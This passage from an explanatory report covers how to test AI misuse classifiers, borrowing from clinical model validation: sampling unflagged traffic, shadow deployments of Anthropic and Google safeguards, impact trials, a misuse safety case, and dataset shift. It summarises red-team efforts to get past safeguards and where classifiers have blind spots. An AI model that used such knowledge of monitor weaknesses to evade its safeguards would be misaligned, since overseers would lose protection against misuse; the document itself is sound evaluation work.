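The team should expect to find no harmful exchanges in the sample if the classifier is good, but this would also happen more than a third of the time with a classifier that misses half of all harm. One harmful exchange in the sample would represent about 100 misses and cut the estimated sensitivity from 100% to 47%. Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in a published study of a cervical cancer test. The study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, and they calculated that one missed case would have reduced this to 70%.

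Enlarging the sample improves the estimate slowly. To show that B's sensitivity was at least 80%, reviewers would need to read about 133,000 unflagged exchanges without finding a harmful one. That would take over 2,200 hours at a minute each, and the sample would probably include at least one of B's ten real misses anyway. Spreading the work over a month of traffic would not reduce the number of labels needed. Reviewers also need to recheck anything they label harmful, since a mislabelling rate of one in 1,000 would produce about ten false misses in a sample of 10,000, and each would add about 100 to the estimated total.

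### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

If the classifier's scores are informative, misses should be more common just below the threshold than among exchanges with very low scores. The team can label a larger share of the exchanges just below the threshold, then correct for the uneven sampling by counting each harmful exchange that reviewers find as the number of exchanges it represents.

Suppose reviewers use half of their 10,000 labels on the 10,000 unflagged exchanges with the highest scores, and the other half on the rest. Eight of B's ten misses are in the higher-scoring group, and reviewers find four of those eight.

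| Unflagged exchanges | Number | Labelled | Weight | Harmful found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| All others | 989,410 | 5,000 | 198 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated sensitivity is 90/(90 + 8), or 92%, which is close to the true 90%. If the team repeated the exercise, reviewers would usually find between two and six of the eight, giving estimates from 88% to 96%. Without the weights, the team would extrapolate from four harmful exchanges in 10,000 to 400 misses and estimate the sensitivity at 18%.

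*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) shows this gain for a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages. The classifier's recall on the full data was 0.950. Estimates from random samples averaged 0.952 with a spread of 0.034. Estimates from weighted samples of 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands averaged 0.951 with a spread of only 0.014. Importance sampling refines this method by giving each item its own chance of selection instead of using bands, and *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) describes it as the more effective of the two.

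But the wage classifier is an easy case, because paragraphs with low scores were very rarely about wages. The method helps least with harmful items that the classifier gives very low scores. In the example, there could be almost 600 misses in the lower band even if none are found among 5,000 exchanges sampled from it, so B's sensitivity could be as low as 13%. The estimate is steadier than the one from the simple random sample, but the guarantee is weaker, since that sample gave a lower limit of 23%. If the team is mainly worried about a kind of harm that the classifier doesn't recognise at all, it should use most of its labels on the lower band.

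Many services already have a lopsided sample, because their reviewers start with the highest scores and never reach the lowest. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019) suggests calculating the harmful share within each score band, then weighting the bands by their share of all traffic. This removes the bias if, within each band, the items reviewers read are as likely to be harmful as the ones they skip. That assumption fails if user complaints determine which items they read. The method also requires reviewers to have read some items in every band.

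### Other ways to find misses

The team can run a second detector on all the traffic. Suppose reviewers confirm 50 harmful exchanges among those the second detector flags, and B also flagged 45 of them. If the two detectors make independent errors, B's sensitivity is about 90%. But if another 100 harmful exchanges a day were of a kind that both detectors miss, the estimate would still be 90%, while B's real sensitivity would be 45%.

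The second detector should therefore work as differently from the first as possible. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on attempts to extract dangerous information from a model and found that an activation probe agreed less with a text classifier than two text classifiers agreed with each other. A probe may be a better check on a text-based guard model than another guard model. It still isn't independent of the guard model, especially if the developer trained both on the same examples, as Anthropic did.

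User reports can reveal harm that no detector flags. They work best when the harm has a victim who can complain, as with harassment on a social platform. Somebody who gets useful instructions for a cyberattack from a chatbot is unlikely to report it. Reports can prove that the classifier misses harmful items but cannot show how many, so a month with few reports is very weak evidence that it misses few. If users report five harmful exchanges that B did not flag, and reviewers confirm them, B's sensitivity is at most 90/95, or about 95%.

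The team can also plant test items with known labels in the live stream and count how many the classifier flags. This checks the surrounding software as well as the model, but the team has to exclude the planted items when it estimates prevalence. In *The Challenge Dataset*, Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues did something similar without a live stream. They collected 410 chest X-rays that included critical and unusual findings, and tested a commercial model on them. Its sensitivity was 20.7 percentage points lower than the 96% its developer had reported, and 43.4 points lower on the critical findings, so 410 images were enough to reveal a serious failure. However, somebody has to think of the test items, and Sanayei and colleagues acknowledge that no list of difficult cases can be complete.

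### Decisions that do not depend on the misses

The team can calculate net benefit without knowing how many harmful exchanges the classifier missed, because net benefit counts only true positives and false positives, and reviewers can find both by reading the flagged exchanges. With p at 1%, B's net benefit is +85 per million exchanges whether it misses 10 harmful ones or 300. To compare two classifiers, the team can run both silently on the same traffic and label everything that either one flags. An existing filter that blocks replies complicates this, because the new classifier never scores the blocked replies.

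B could therefore meet the example's written requirement, a net benefit above zero and above that of the existing system, from labelled flags alone. The company still could not claim that little harm gets through. B lets through a tenth of all harmful exchanges if it misses ten, and about three-quarters if it misses 300. A company deciding whether a model is safe to release with B as its main safeguard needs to know which share is closer to the truth.

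### Published results from Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's newer Constitutional Classifiers have the best-documented shadow deployment of any safety classifier. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe scored every exchange and escalated about 5.5% of them to a second stage, which combined the probe's score with one from a separate language model. The full system would have refused 0.05% of queries, compared with a published 0.38% for the earlier generation.

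That comparison exaggerates the improvement. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the 0.38% increase in refusals on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations. The increase was about 19 conversations, so the margin of error is wide. Cunningham and colleagues also report a production figure of 0.073% for their own version of the earlier system. By that measure, refusals fell by about a third. Two intermediate designs refused even less, 0.038% and 0.036%, but needed far more computation than the final one.

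The 0.05% refusal rate is an upper bound on the false-positive rate and provides no evidence about sensitivity. The bound is quite tight. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught them all, 100 of every 500 refusals would be correct and the false-positive rate would be 0.04%. To estimate sensitivity, reviewers would need to sample the exchanges the system let through. Of every million exchanges, the probe passed about 945,000 and the second stage cleared about 54,500. Reviewers could sample these two groups separately. The cleared group is small enough to sample heavily, but the passed group matters more if the probe has blind spots. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, warn that a two-stage system's good results on a fixed test set may not last if attackers find the first stage easier to fool.

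Anthropic's evidence about misses comes from red-teaming instead. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to get answers to eight dangerous questions. They found one method that got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, and none that did so for all eight. This is good evidence that defeating the system takes skill and time, but adversarial tests do not estimate what share of ordinary misuse gets through.

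Kramár and colleagues tested Google's Gemini probes on stored user traffic, which is a step short of a silent trial. Their chosen probe flagged 0.7% of short, harmless coding prompts and 1.23% of very long prompts made by adding whole code repositories to users' requests. At a million exchanges a day, 0.7% would mean 7,000 false alarms a day. Coding requests look more like cyberattacks than most chats do, so the rate on general traffic might be lower. Passing uncertain cases to a larger model could reduce it further, but the size of any reduction can only be measured on live traffic.

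### Reading users' conversations

Sampling unflagged traffic means reading the private conversations of people who have done nothing to attract suspicion. With ten misses among 999,410 unflagged exchanges, reviewers would read about 100,000 random exchanges for each miss they found, compared with about 1,250 in the upper band of the weighted sample. Sampling near the threshold intrudes on fewer people for each miss found, but it does little to find the confident mistakes described earlier.

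Kramár and colleagues removed personal information from the traffic they used, which is a sensible minimum. Removing it does not always make a conversation anonymous, because someone describing a rare illness and a dispute at work may be recognisable without a name. It can also destroy evidence that a request is harmful, as when software deletes the name and address from a request to find a former partner's home.

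Another option is to have a language model label the whole sample and show reviewers only the exchanges it flags as harmful. This spares most users from having a stranger read their messages, but the model will miss some harmful exchanges, so reviewers would still need to read a small random sample of those it did not flag. Asking users for permission avoids the intrusion but biases the sample, since people who misuse the service have good reason to refuse. If a business customer's contract forbids the provider from reading its traffic, the results do not cover that customer, and the customer may have to run its own trial.

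In hospitals, an ethics board reviews this kind of intrusion. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says that silent trials in the United States typically qualify for a faster form of review, which must also consider bias between groups of patients. An AI company can do something similar by having someone outside the classifier team approve the sample size, the list of people who may read the exchanges, and the schedule for deleting them. The approval should also cover what reviewers do if they find a credible threat to someone's life. They should act on it, even though the trial is meant to be silent, and record the classifier's score and their own label so that the exchange still counts in the results.

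## Third gate: does using the classifier reduce harm?

An impact study tests whether acting on a classifier's flags does any good, which a silent trial cannot show. Few clinical models ever undergo an impact study, and some that had passed every earlier test made no difference to patients.

### How a correct flag can prevent nothing

Suppose classifier B goes live and catches 90 of the day's 100 harmful exchanges, just as it did in testing. Because the queue has so many false alarms, reviewers dismiss a third of the correct flags and stop only the other 60 exchanges. Half of the 60 people they stop get the same answer from another company's chatbot, and a third of the remaining 30 find it with a search engine. The classifier has a sensitivity of 90%, but the service has kept harmful help from only 20 people.

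B also flags 500 harmless exchanges a day. If reviewers wrongly uphold one flag in ten, they turn away 50 people with legitimate questions. These figures are invented, but none of the earlier gates measures the losses. The service's logs would also miss some of them, because a user who goes to a competitor looks the same there as one who gives up.

### Ways to make the comparison

The simplest design randomises individuals. For example, software could flag harmful exchanges for a random half of users, while the other half keep only their existing protection. But reviewers can learn from the flags, which makes the two halves harder to compare. Kappen, van Klei and colleagues (2018) explain in *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* that doctors who see a model's predictions for some patients may get better at judging similar patients without it, which shrinks the measured difference.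 They prefer to randomise clusters, such as whole hospitals or individual doctors with all their patients. A moderation service could randomise review teams.

Clusters make a trial much larger, because outcomes within a cluster tend to be alike. The required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the average cluster size and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same cluster. For a trial of a model that predicts nausea after surgery, the planners needed 295 patients per group before allowing for clustering. With 175 patients per anaesthetist and an assumed correlation of 0.1, they needed about 5,430.

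| Design | When a service can use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise users or exchanges | The action affects mainly that user | Reviewers who handle both groups learn from the flags |
| Randomise clusters, such as review teams | The classifier changes how a team works | Needs many more exchanges |
| Stepped introduction: switch clusters on in random order | The company will launch everywhere anyway | Misuse may change during the rollout |
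| Regression discontinuity: compare items just above and just below the threshold | The threshold is fixed and many items score close to it | Measures the effect only at the threshold |
| Before-and-after comparison | Everybody switches at once | Credits the classifier with anything else that changed |

A before-and-after comparison is especially weak for AI services because they often launch a new classifier together with a new model or policy. Stepped introduction avoids much of this problem with little extra effort, since each team also serves as its own comparison.

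Randomisation also raises an ethical objection. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, point out that leaving some users unmoderated exposes other people to harm, and that malicious users could exploit this. The objection is weaker when the comparison group keeps the existing safeguards, and weaker still when a trial compares two responses to the same flag, such as a refusal and a warning.

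Whatever its design, the study should compare using the classifier with what people already do. In the nausea trial, anaesthetists who never saw the model's predictions also gave more preventive drugs to patients at higher risk. A classifier likewise has to reduce harm beyond what user reports and reviewers' own judgement already achieve.

### What happened when clinicians saw the warnings

The nausea model had been externally validated, and researchers had updated it for the Dutch hospital where the trial took place. Its AUROC there was a modest 0.68, but its calibration slope was 1.00. The trial randomised 79 anaesthetists, who treated more than 12,000 patients. Half the anaesthetists saw each patient's predicted risk on screen during the operation, with no advice on how to respond.

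Anaesthetists who saw the predictions gave more preventive drugs, particularly to high-risk patients. Yet 41% of their patients had nausea or vomiting, compared with 43% of the other anaesthetists' patients, a difference that could be due to chance. Kappen and colleagues could not tell whether the predictions were too weak, the change in prescribing was too small or the drugs were less effective than expected. In interviews, anaesthetists, who mostly decide by intuition, said that turning a probability into a decision took effort.

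The researchers then tried the same model in the same hospital, this time adding a treatment recommendation. *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model* (2015) reports a before-and-after study of 1,483 patients in which the odds of nausea fell by 40%. If 43% of patients would otherwise have had nausea, this would reduce the figure to about 31%. Because the study compared two periods, something other than the recommendations may have contributed to the fall. Of the 42 senior anaesthetists in this study, 34 had taken part in the earlier trial and received its results, which may have changed their prescribing anyway. Still, the improvement was greatest in the patients at highest risk, where a real effect of the recommendations should be largest.

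A trial of alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that doctors often miss, had a more troubling result. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) randomised 6,030 patients in six US hospitals. For half of them, an alert appeared when a clinician opened the patient's record. Clinicians noticed the alerts and ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of these patients, compared with 34.8% of the others. But within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with alerts had died, needed dialysis or got worse, compared with 20.9% of those without.

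In the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6% of those without. Wilson and colleagues examined the extra fluids, the type of clinician who received the alerts and fatigue from other alerts, but found that none of these explained the difference. The finding comes from a secondary analysis with 92 deaths, so it justifies further study but doesn't prove that alerts cause deaths. It does undermine the assumption that a warning can do no harm. The trial went ahead without patients' consent on the grounds that an informational alert carried minimal risk.

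Kidney alerts had looked better in studies with weaker designs. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* counts ten non-randomised studies, seven of which reported better outcomes for patients, and three randomised trials with less favourable results. Wilson and colleagues cite a before-and-after study of 64,512 patients in which mortality fell from 10.2% to 9.4%, and a stepped trial covering 24,059 episodes of kidney injury in which mortality did not change. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies and found that alerts were associated with less worsening of the injury but not with fewer deaths.

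As with nausea, more specific advice may help. *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (Zoler, 2022) describes a later randomised trial with more than 5,000 participants, in which the alerts were about drugs that could make the injury worse. Clinicians stopped more of those drugs, and outcomes improved in one subgroup. A moderation team could run the same kind of test by showing some reviewers only a score, such as 0.83, and others the relevant policy rule and a suggested action. Automatic blocking would prevent reviewers from ignoring a flag or correcting a false one.

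The Swedish mammography trial is a success with a better design than most. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on almost 106,000 women randomised to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. The AI system decided whether a scan needed one or two readers and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

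The main outcome was interval cancers, which screening misses and which appear between rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The researchers decided beforehand that AI would pass if its rate was no more than 20% higher than the rate without it. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI passed, but the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity was higher with AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists also had less reading to do with AI.

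Two features of the trial would be hard to copy in a chat service. Radiologists already had an effective response to a suspicious scan. The researchers could also count missed cancers, because these are usually discovered within a couple of years, whereas harmful chats that a classifier misses can rarely be counted.

### Good predictions that make things worse

Checking that a deployed classifier still predicts well may not be enough to show that it reduces harm, because acting on a prediction can change the outcome. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital uses a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival, those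 with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so this policy withholds it from the patients who would benefit more.

Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and the hospital used to treat them all.

| | Alive at six months, before the model | Alive at six months, with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Fast-growing tumours | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
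| All patients | 120 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Model's AUROC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Withholding treatment causes twenty more deaths, but it also improves the model's AUROC by widening the gap in death rates between the groups. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would think the launch had gone well.

A model that helps patients can also look useless. Suppose that before a model is introduced, 50 of 100 high-risk patients and 30 of 100 low-risk patients have heart attacks. The model then prompts doctors to give the high-risk group a drug that cuts its heart attacks to 30. Twenty people avoid a heart attack, but the AUROC falls from 0.60 to 0.50, which is no better than chance.

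Calibration is the same in both cases, because the model predicted 50% for the group whose treatment changed and the observed figure was 30%. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model which is perfectly calibrated both before and after deployment cannot have improved treatment decisions, because either the decisions stayed the same or they changed only for patients whom the treatment does not affect. Their results on the AUROC cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no predictor and a hospital that previously treated everybody or nobody. They recommend a cluster-randomised trial that compares patients' outcomes directly.

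A classifier that judges single exchanges is less prone to this problem, since blocking a request doesn't change whether the request broke the policy. The danger is greater for systems that predict what a user will do next. For example, a platform might score warned users on their risk of breaking the rules again, and stop explaining its decisions to those it considers hopeless. If explanations help people follow the rules, more of those users will break them again, which will make the scores appear more accurate.

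### Facebook's threshold as a natural experiment

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's owner, Meta, measured the effect of automated moderation without randomising anyone. They used 412 million public comments that adult US users posted in English from June to August 2022. A classifier scored comments for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold, and readers saw them only if they changed a setting. It deleted comments that scored above a higher threshold and warned the people who wrote them.

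Comments just above and just below a threshold are almost alike, but Facebook treats them differently, almost as if at random. The threshold doesn't fully determine which comments are deleted, because user reports can lead to the deletion of a low-scoring comment and other systems can spare a high-scoring one. The researchers therefore divided the jump in the outcome at the threshold by the jump in the probability of deletion. If crossing the threshold raised the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points and reduced later violations by 0.06 per user, each deletion would prevent 0.12 later violations on average.

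For each comment, they counted the later comments that Facebook hid or deleted, both in the same thread and by the same user.

| | Average just below the threshold | Change due to deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Short threads: later comments hidden or deleted | 1.5 | −0.95 |
| Short threads: all later comments | 27.7 | −13.2 |
| First-time offenders, next 7 days: comments hidden or deleted | 0.23 | −0.12 |
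| First-time offenders, next 7 days: all comments | 13 | −4.6 |

Short threads are those with 20 or fewer comments before the deletion. In these threads, most of the benefit remained when the researchers left out the deleted comment's author, so deleting one comment seems to have discouraged other people from breaking the rules. They found no significant effect in longer threads, possibly because fewer people would have seen any one comment.

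Part of the improvement came from people commenting less. Dividing violations by comments roughly corrects for this, and the resulting rate fell by about 30% in short threads and a quarter among first-time offenders. After 28 days, first-time offenders were commenting about as much as they would have without the deletion, but still had fewer comments hidden or deleted. This is fairly good evidence that deletion changed their behavior and did not just drive them away.

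Hiding comments had no significant effect on anything the researchers measured, though it still reduces how many people see a comment. Deletion came with a warning, and with a day's suspension for repeat offenders, so the warning may account for much of deletion's effect. The comparison probably understates the effect of deletion, because Facebook was already hiding the comments just below the deletion threshold.

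The results apply only at the thresholds Facebook had chosen, and are weak evidence about blatant threats that score far above them. The outcome also counts only what Facebook's moderation caught, so a user who learned to avoid detection would look like one who had reformed. Any service with a fixed threshold, stored scores and enough traffic could repeat the analysis with little effort. A better version would have reviewers label a sample of users' later messages without knowing whether the first message scored above or below the threshold.

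### When nobody can count the disasters

None of these designs works for rare and severe misuse. Suppose an unprotected AI service would contribute to one catastrophe every ten years. A year-long trial that left half the users unprotected would have about a 5% chance of a catastrophe in that half, and no company should run it.

The substitute is an argument built from things people can measure. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) worked with AISI on one such argument, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In theirs, a hypothetical developer claims that an AI assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise expected yearly harm above a set limit. The case covers people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause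 large-scale harm.

The developer first measures how much effort it takes to get harmful requests answered. Specialists in the threat write a representative set of these requests, and a red team of paid testers tries to get the system to answer them. For each tester, the developer plots the time spent against the number of requests answered, giving partial credit for partly useful answers. If the system would have banned a tester's account, the tester keeps working, but the developer adds the time it would take to get a new account, which it estimates in a separate test.

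The developer then converts effort into risk. Specialists estimate the number of attempts a year, *a*, the damage from a successful one, *D*, and how long people are willing to keep trying. They also estimate p(t), the probability that someone who invests time *t* succeeds. The expected yearly damage is

risk = a × D × (average of p(t) over the times people invest)

The calculation needs p(t) for a world without the assistant, for an unprotected assistant and for a protected one. Only the last depends on the safeguards. If someone makes *r* requests at a rate of *Q* a day, and getting past the safeguards for all of them takes E(r) extra days, then

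p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

With the safeguards, the attempt is as likely to succeed as before but takes longer, and some people give up before succeeding.

Suppose there are 100 attempts a year and getting past the safeguards always takes two months. Someone willing to spend six months then has four months of useful work with the assistant, which we assume gives a 2% chance of success.

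| Time the person will invest | Attempts | No assistant | Unprotected assistant | Protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50 | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 6 months | 20 | 1% | 4% | 2% |
| Expected successes a year | 100 | 0.23 | 1.15 | 0.43 |

The unprotected assistant adds 0.92 expected successes a year and the protected one adds 0.20, so the safeguards remove almost four-fifths of the added risk. Multiplying 0.20 by the damage per success gives the expected added damage per year, which can be compared with the limit. A red-team result like Anthropic's 1,736 hours is only one input to such a calculation, and risk can't be estimated from it alone.

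### Testing the assumptions

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They list six assumptions and accept that some are false, though they think a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values.

One assumption is that the number of attempts is fixed. An assistant might encourage attempts by people who would not otherwise have tried. In the example, doubling the attempts would raise the protected assistant's added risk from 0.20 to 0.63. Another assumption is that time is the only thing the assistant changes. This fails if the assistant enables a novice to do something they could not have done with any amount of time.

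The model also treats attempts as independent, but people share what they learn. If one person published a reliable way past the safeguards, the two-month delay could disappear for everyone at once, and the figures in the protected column would rise towards those in the unprotected one. The safety case therefore requires red-teaming to continue after launch and gives the developer one month to fix a serious weakness or restrict access. In a simulation with example values, risk took three months to pass the limit after the safeguards failed completely, because novices take a long time to complete an attempt. A month would be far too slow for harms that take a few days or a handful of requests, a problem that Clymer and colleagues leave open.

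They also assume that people make the same requests in the same order as they would with an unprotected assistant. But someone might look up the most heavily guarded answers elsewhere and spend less time trying to get past the safeguards than the red team did. The calculation does not cover skilled or well-funded groups unless the developer can show that the assistant would not help them.

Like AISI's five-step procedure, the calculation leaves out how much the classifier hinders harmless users. The developer has to assess that separately, and refusals of legitimate questions are common enough to measure in an ordinary randomised trial.

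### What the unprotected model adds

A safeguard can remove only the risk that the assistant adds, so the gap between the first two probability columns matters as much as any property of the classifier. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that gap directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomised 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence.

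Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without them. The models may still have helped a little. People who had them did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. They also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

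With 1.4 in the example, the unprotected assistant would raise expected successes from 0.23 to about 0.32, and even a perfect classifier could prevent only 0.09 a year instead of 0.92. With the top of the range, 2.62, it could prevent at most 0.37. These estimates are rough, because succeeding at a laboratory task is different from causing a disaster, and students working fixed hours for eight weeks may differ from someone determined to do harm.

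Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a substantial benefit. It also tested models from mid-2025, which often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and reagents for one of the tasks. Models have improved a great deal since then. If a newer model made success five times as likely, as in the original example, the same classifier, with the same sensitivity and false-positive rate, would have ten times as much risk to remove.

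A developer can also use this kind of trial to argue that no classifier is needed. AISI describes an "inability" safety case, which claims that a model would not add unacceptable risk even without safeguards. Hong and colleagues' result gives some support to this claim for the models they tested, but a developer would need new evidence to make it for a more capable model.

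## How a validated classifier goes out of date

Passing all three gates shows that a classifier worked for the traffic, policy and AI model at the time of testing. All of these keep changing while the classifier stays fixed. Dataset shift is the general term for a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it is used on.

### Three kinds of dataset shift

Let x be an item the classifier scores and y its correct label, 1 if the item is harmful and 0 if not. P(x) describes how common each kind of item is, P(y) describes how common harmful items are, and P(y given x) is the probability that an item with content x is harmful.

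| What changes | Clinical example | Moderation example |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs: P(x) changes but P(y given x) does not | A city hospital takes over rural clinics and sees a different mix of patients | An AI service adds a coding tool, and users send long programs as well as short chats |
| The prevalence: P(y) changes but P(x given y) does not | Kidney injury becomes less common among a health system's patients | An election brings more threats, worded like the old ones |
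| The relation between input and harm: P(y given x) changes | A more sensitive blood test picks up tiny amounts of troponin, a sign of heart damage, so "detectable troponin" no longer means what it did | A new policy forbids something that the old one allowed |

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) list the merger and the troponin test among their examples in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*.

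A change in the mix of inputs can multiply false alarms even if the classifier flags each kind of message at the same rate as before. Suppose classifier B screens a million exchanges a day and flags 1% of harmless programming questions and 0.04% of other harmless exchanges. If programming makes up 1% of traffic, B raises about 500 false alarms a day. If a new coding tool increases that share to 10%, B raises about 1,360.

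If only prevalence changes, sensitivity, the false-positive rate and the AUROC stay the same, but the positive predictive value and calibration change. If harmful exchanges doubled to 200 a day, B would catch 180 of them, and the share of its flags that were correct would rise from 15% to 26%.

The relation between input and harm can change overnight. Suppose a revised policy adds 50 exchanges a day to the harmful category, and B flags none of them. Its sensitivity falls from 90% to 60%, although the traffic and the classifier's scores have not changed. Detecting the drop requires new labels made under the new policy. Llama Guard's developers, for example, changed its categories of harm between releases, so Shire and Kim (2026) exclude its successive versions from their main comparisons in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*.

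### The sepsis alerts that Michigan switched off

In practice, these kinds of shift often occur together. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the Epic Sepsis Model because it was raising false alerts. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee responsible, explain that COVID-19 had fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Many more patients now had fevers caused by a virus.

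*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's alerts at Michigan and three other health systems in the third week before and the third week after each system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

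Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left them with fewer of their healthier patients. If the number of alerts had stayed at 953 a day, this would have raised the share of patients with alerts to only 14%. The extra 410 alerts a day must have come from sicker patients, fevers with a different cause, or both. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so we cannot tell from their figures how many alerts were false. Michigan paused the alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, when nurses reported too many alerts.

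A moderation team faces the same problem when flags suddenly rise. Suppose B's flags go from 590 to 1,090 a day. Harmful exchanges may have risen from 100 to about 656 a day, or the false-positive rate may have doubled. The team could tell which had happened by reading a sample of the flagged exchanges, because about 54% of the flags would be correct in the first case and about 8% in the second.

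### Correcting a score for prevalence

If only the prevalence has changed, a team can correct the scores with simple arithmetic. Bayes' theorem gives the odds that an item is harmful:

P(y = 1 given x) / P(y = 0 given x) = [P(x given y = 1) / P(x given y = 0)] × [P(y = 1) / P(y = 0)]

The first bracket measures how much more typical the item is of harmful content than of harmless content. The second is the prevalence expressed as odds. When only the prevalence changes, the first bracket stays the same, so dividing the new equation by the old one gives

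new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

Suppose a developer calibrated a classifier on test data in which half the items were harmful, and it now gives an exchange a score of 0.99. That score corresponds to odds of 99 to 1 that the exchange is harmful, based on prevalence odds of 1 in the test data. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful on the live service, the prevalence odds there are 1/9,999. The corrected odds that this exchange is harmful are therefore 99/9,999, a probability of about 1%.

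| Score calibrated on half-harmful data | Probability of harm at one in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 1% |
| 0.999 | 9% |
| 0.9999 | 50% |

A team that wants to review exchanges with at least a 1% chance of being harmful needs a threshold of about 0.99 on the old scale. To block exchanges with at least a 20% chance, it needs a threshold of 0.9996. A classifier that rounds its scores to two decimal places cannot be used with the second threshold, because it gives the same score to exchanges with very different chances of being harmful.

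The correction works only if the original scores were well calibrated at the very top of the range, which is hard to check. If they were, only one in 2,500 items with a score of 0.9996 in the half-harmful test data would be harmless, so the team would need about 25,000 items with that score to find ten harmless ones.

The formula also assumes that harmful and harmless items each look the same as before, and that only their proportions have changed. If prevalence rises because people have started a new kind of fraud, the formula will raise the odds of being harmful by the same factor for every item, including items that resemble only the old frauds. And since it never changes the order of the scores, it cannot help a classifier that ranks the new fraud below ordinary messages.

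### Calibration drift in medicine

A fixed clinical prediction model can lose calibration over a decade while its AUROC hardly changes. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of models that predict kidney injury in hospital patients. Researchers built them on 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested them on admissions up to 2012. The AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated the risk.

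Over the same years, the share of patients with a kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. By the formula above, a predicted risk of 10% should then have become about 8%. Patients were also older, more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer, and they took more medication. The original study, *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), compared seven modelling methods. Overprediction grew over time in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the machine-learning ones, so models built on the same data can go out of date at different speeds.

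EuroSCORE, which predicts whether a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery, drifted much more. Van Calster and colleagues report on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland.

| | Predicted deaths | Observed deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the period (2001) | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| End of the period (2011) | 7.6% | 2.8% |

Predicted risk rose because patients were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack. Observed deaths fell, probably because surgery and anaesthesia had improved. The AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no lasting decline. By the end, a death rate of 5% at a hospital with a typical mix of patients would have been almost twice the average but still lower than EuroSCORE predicted.

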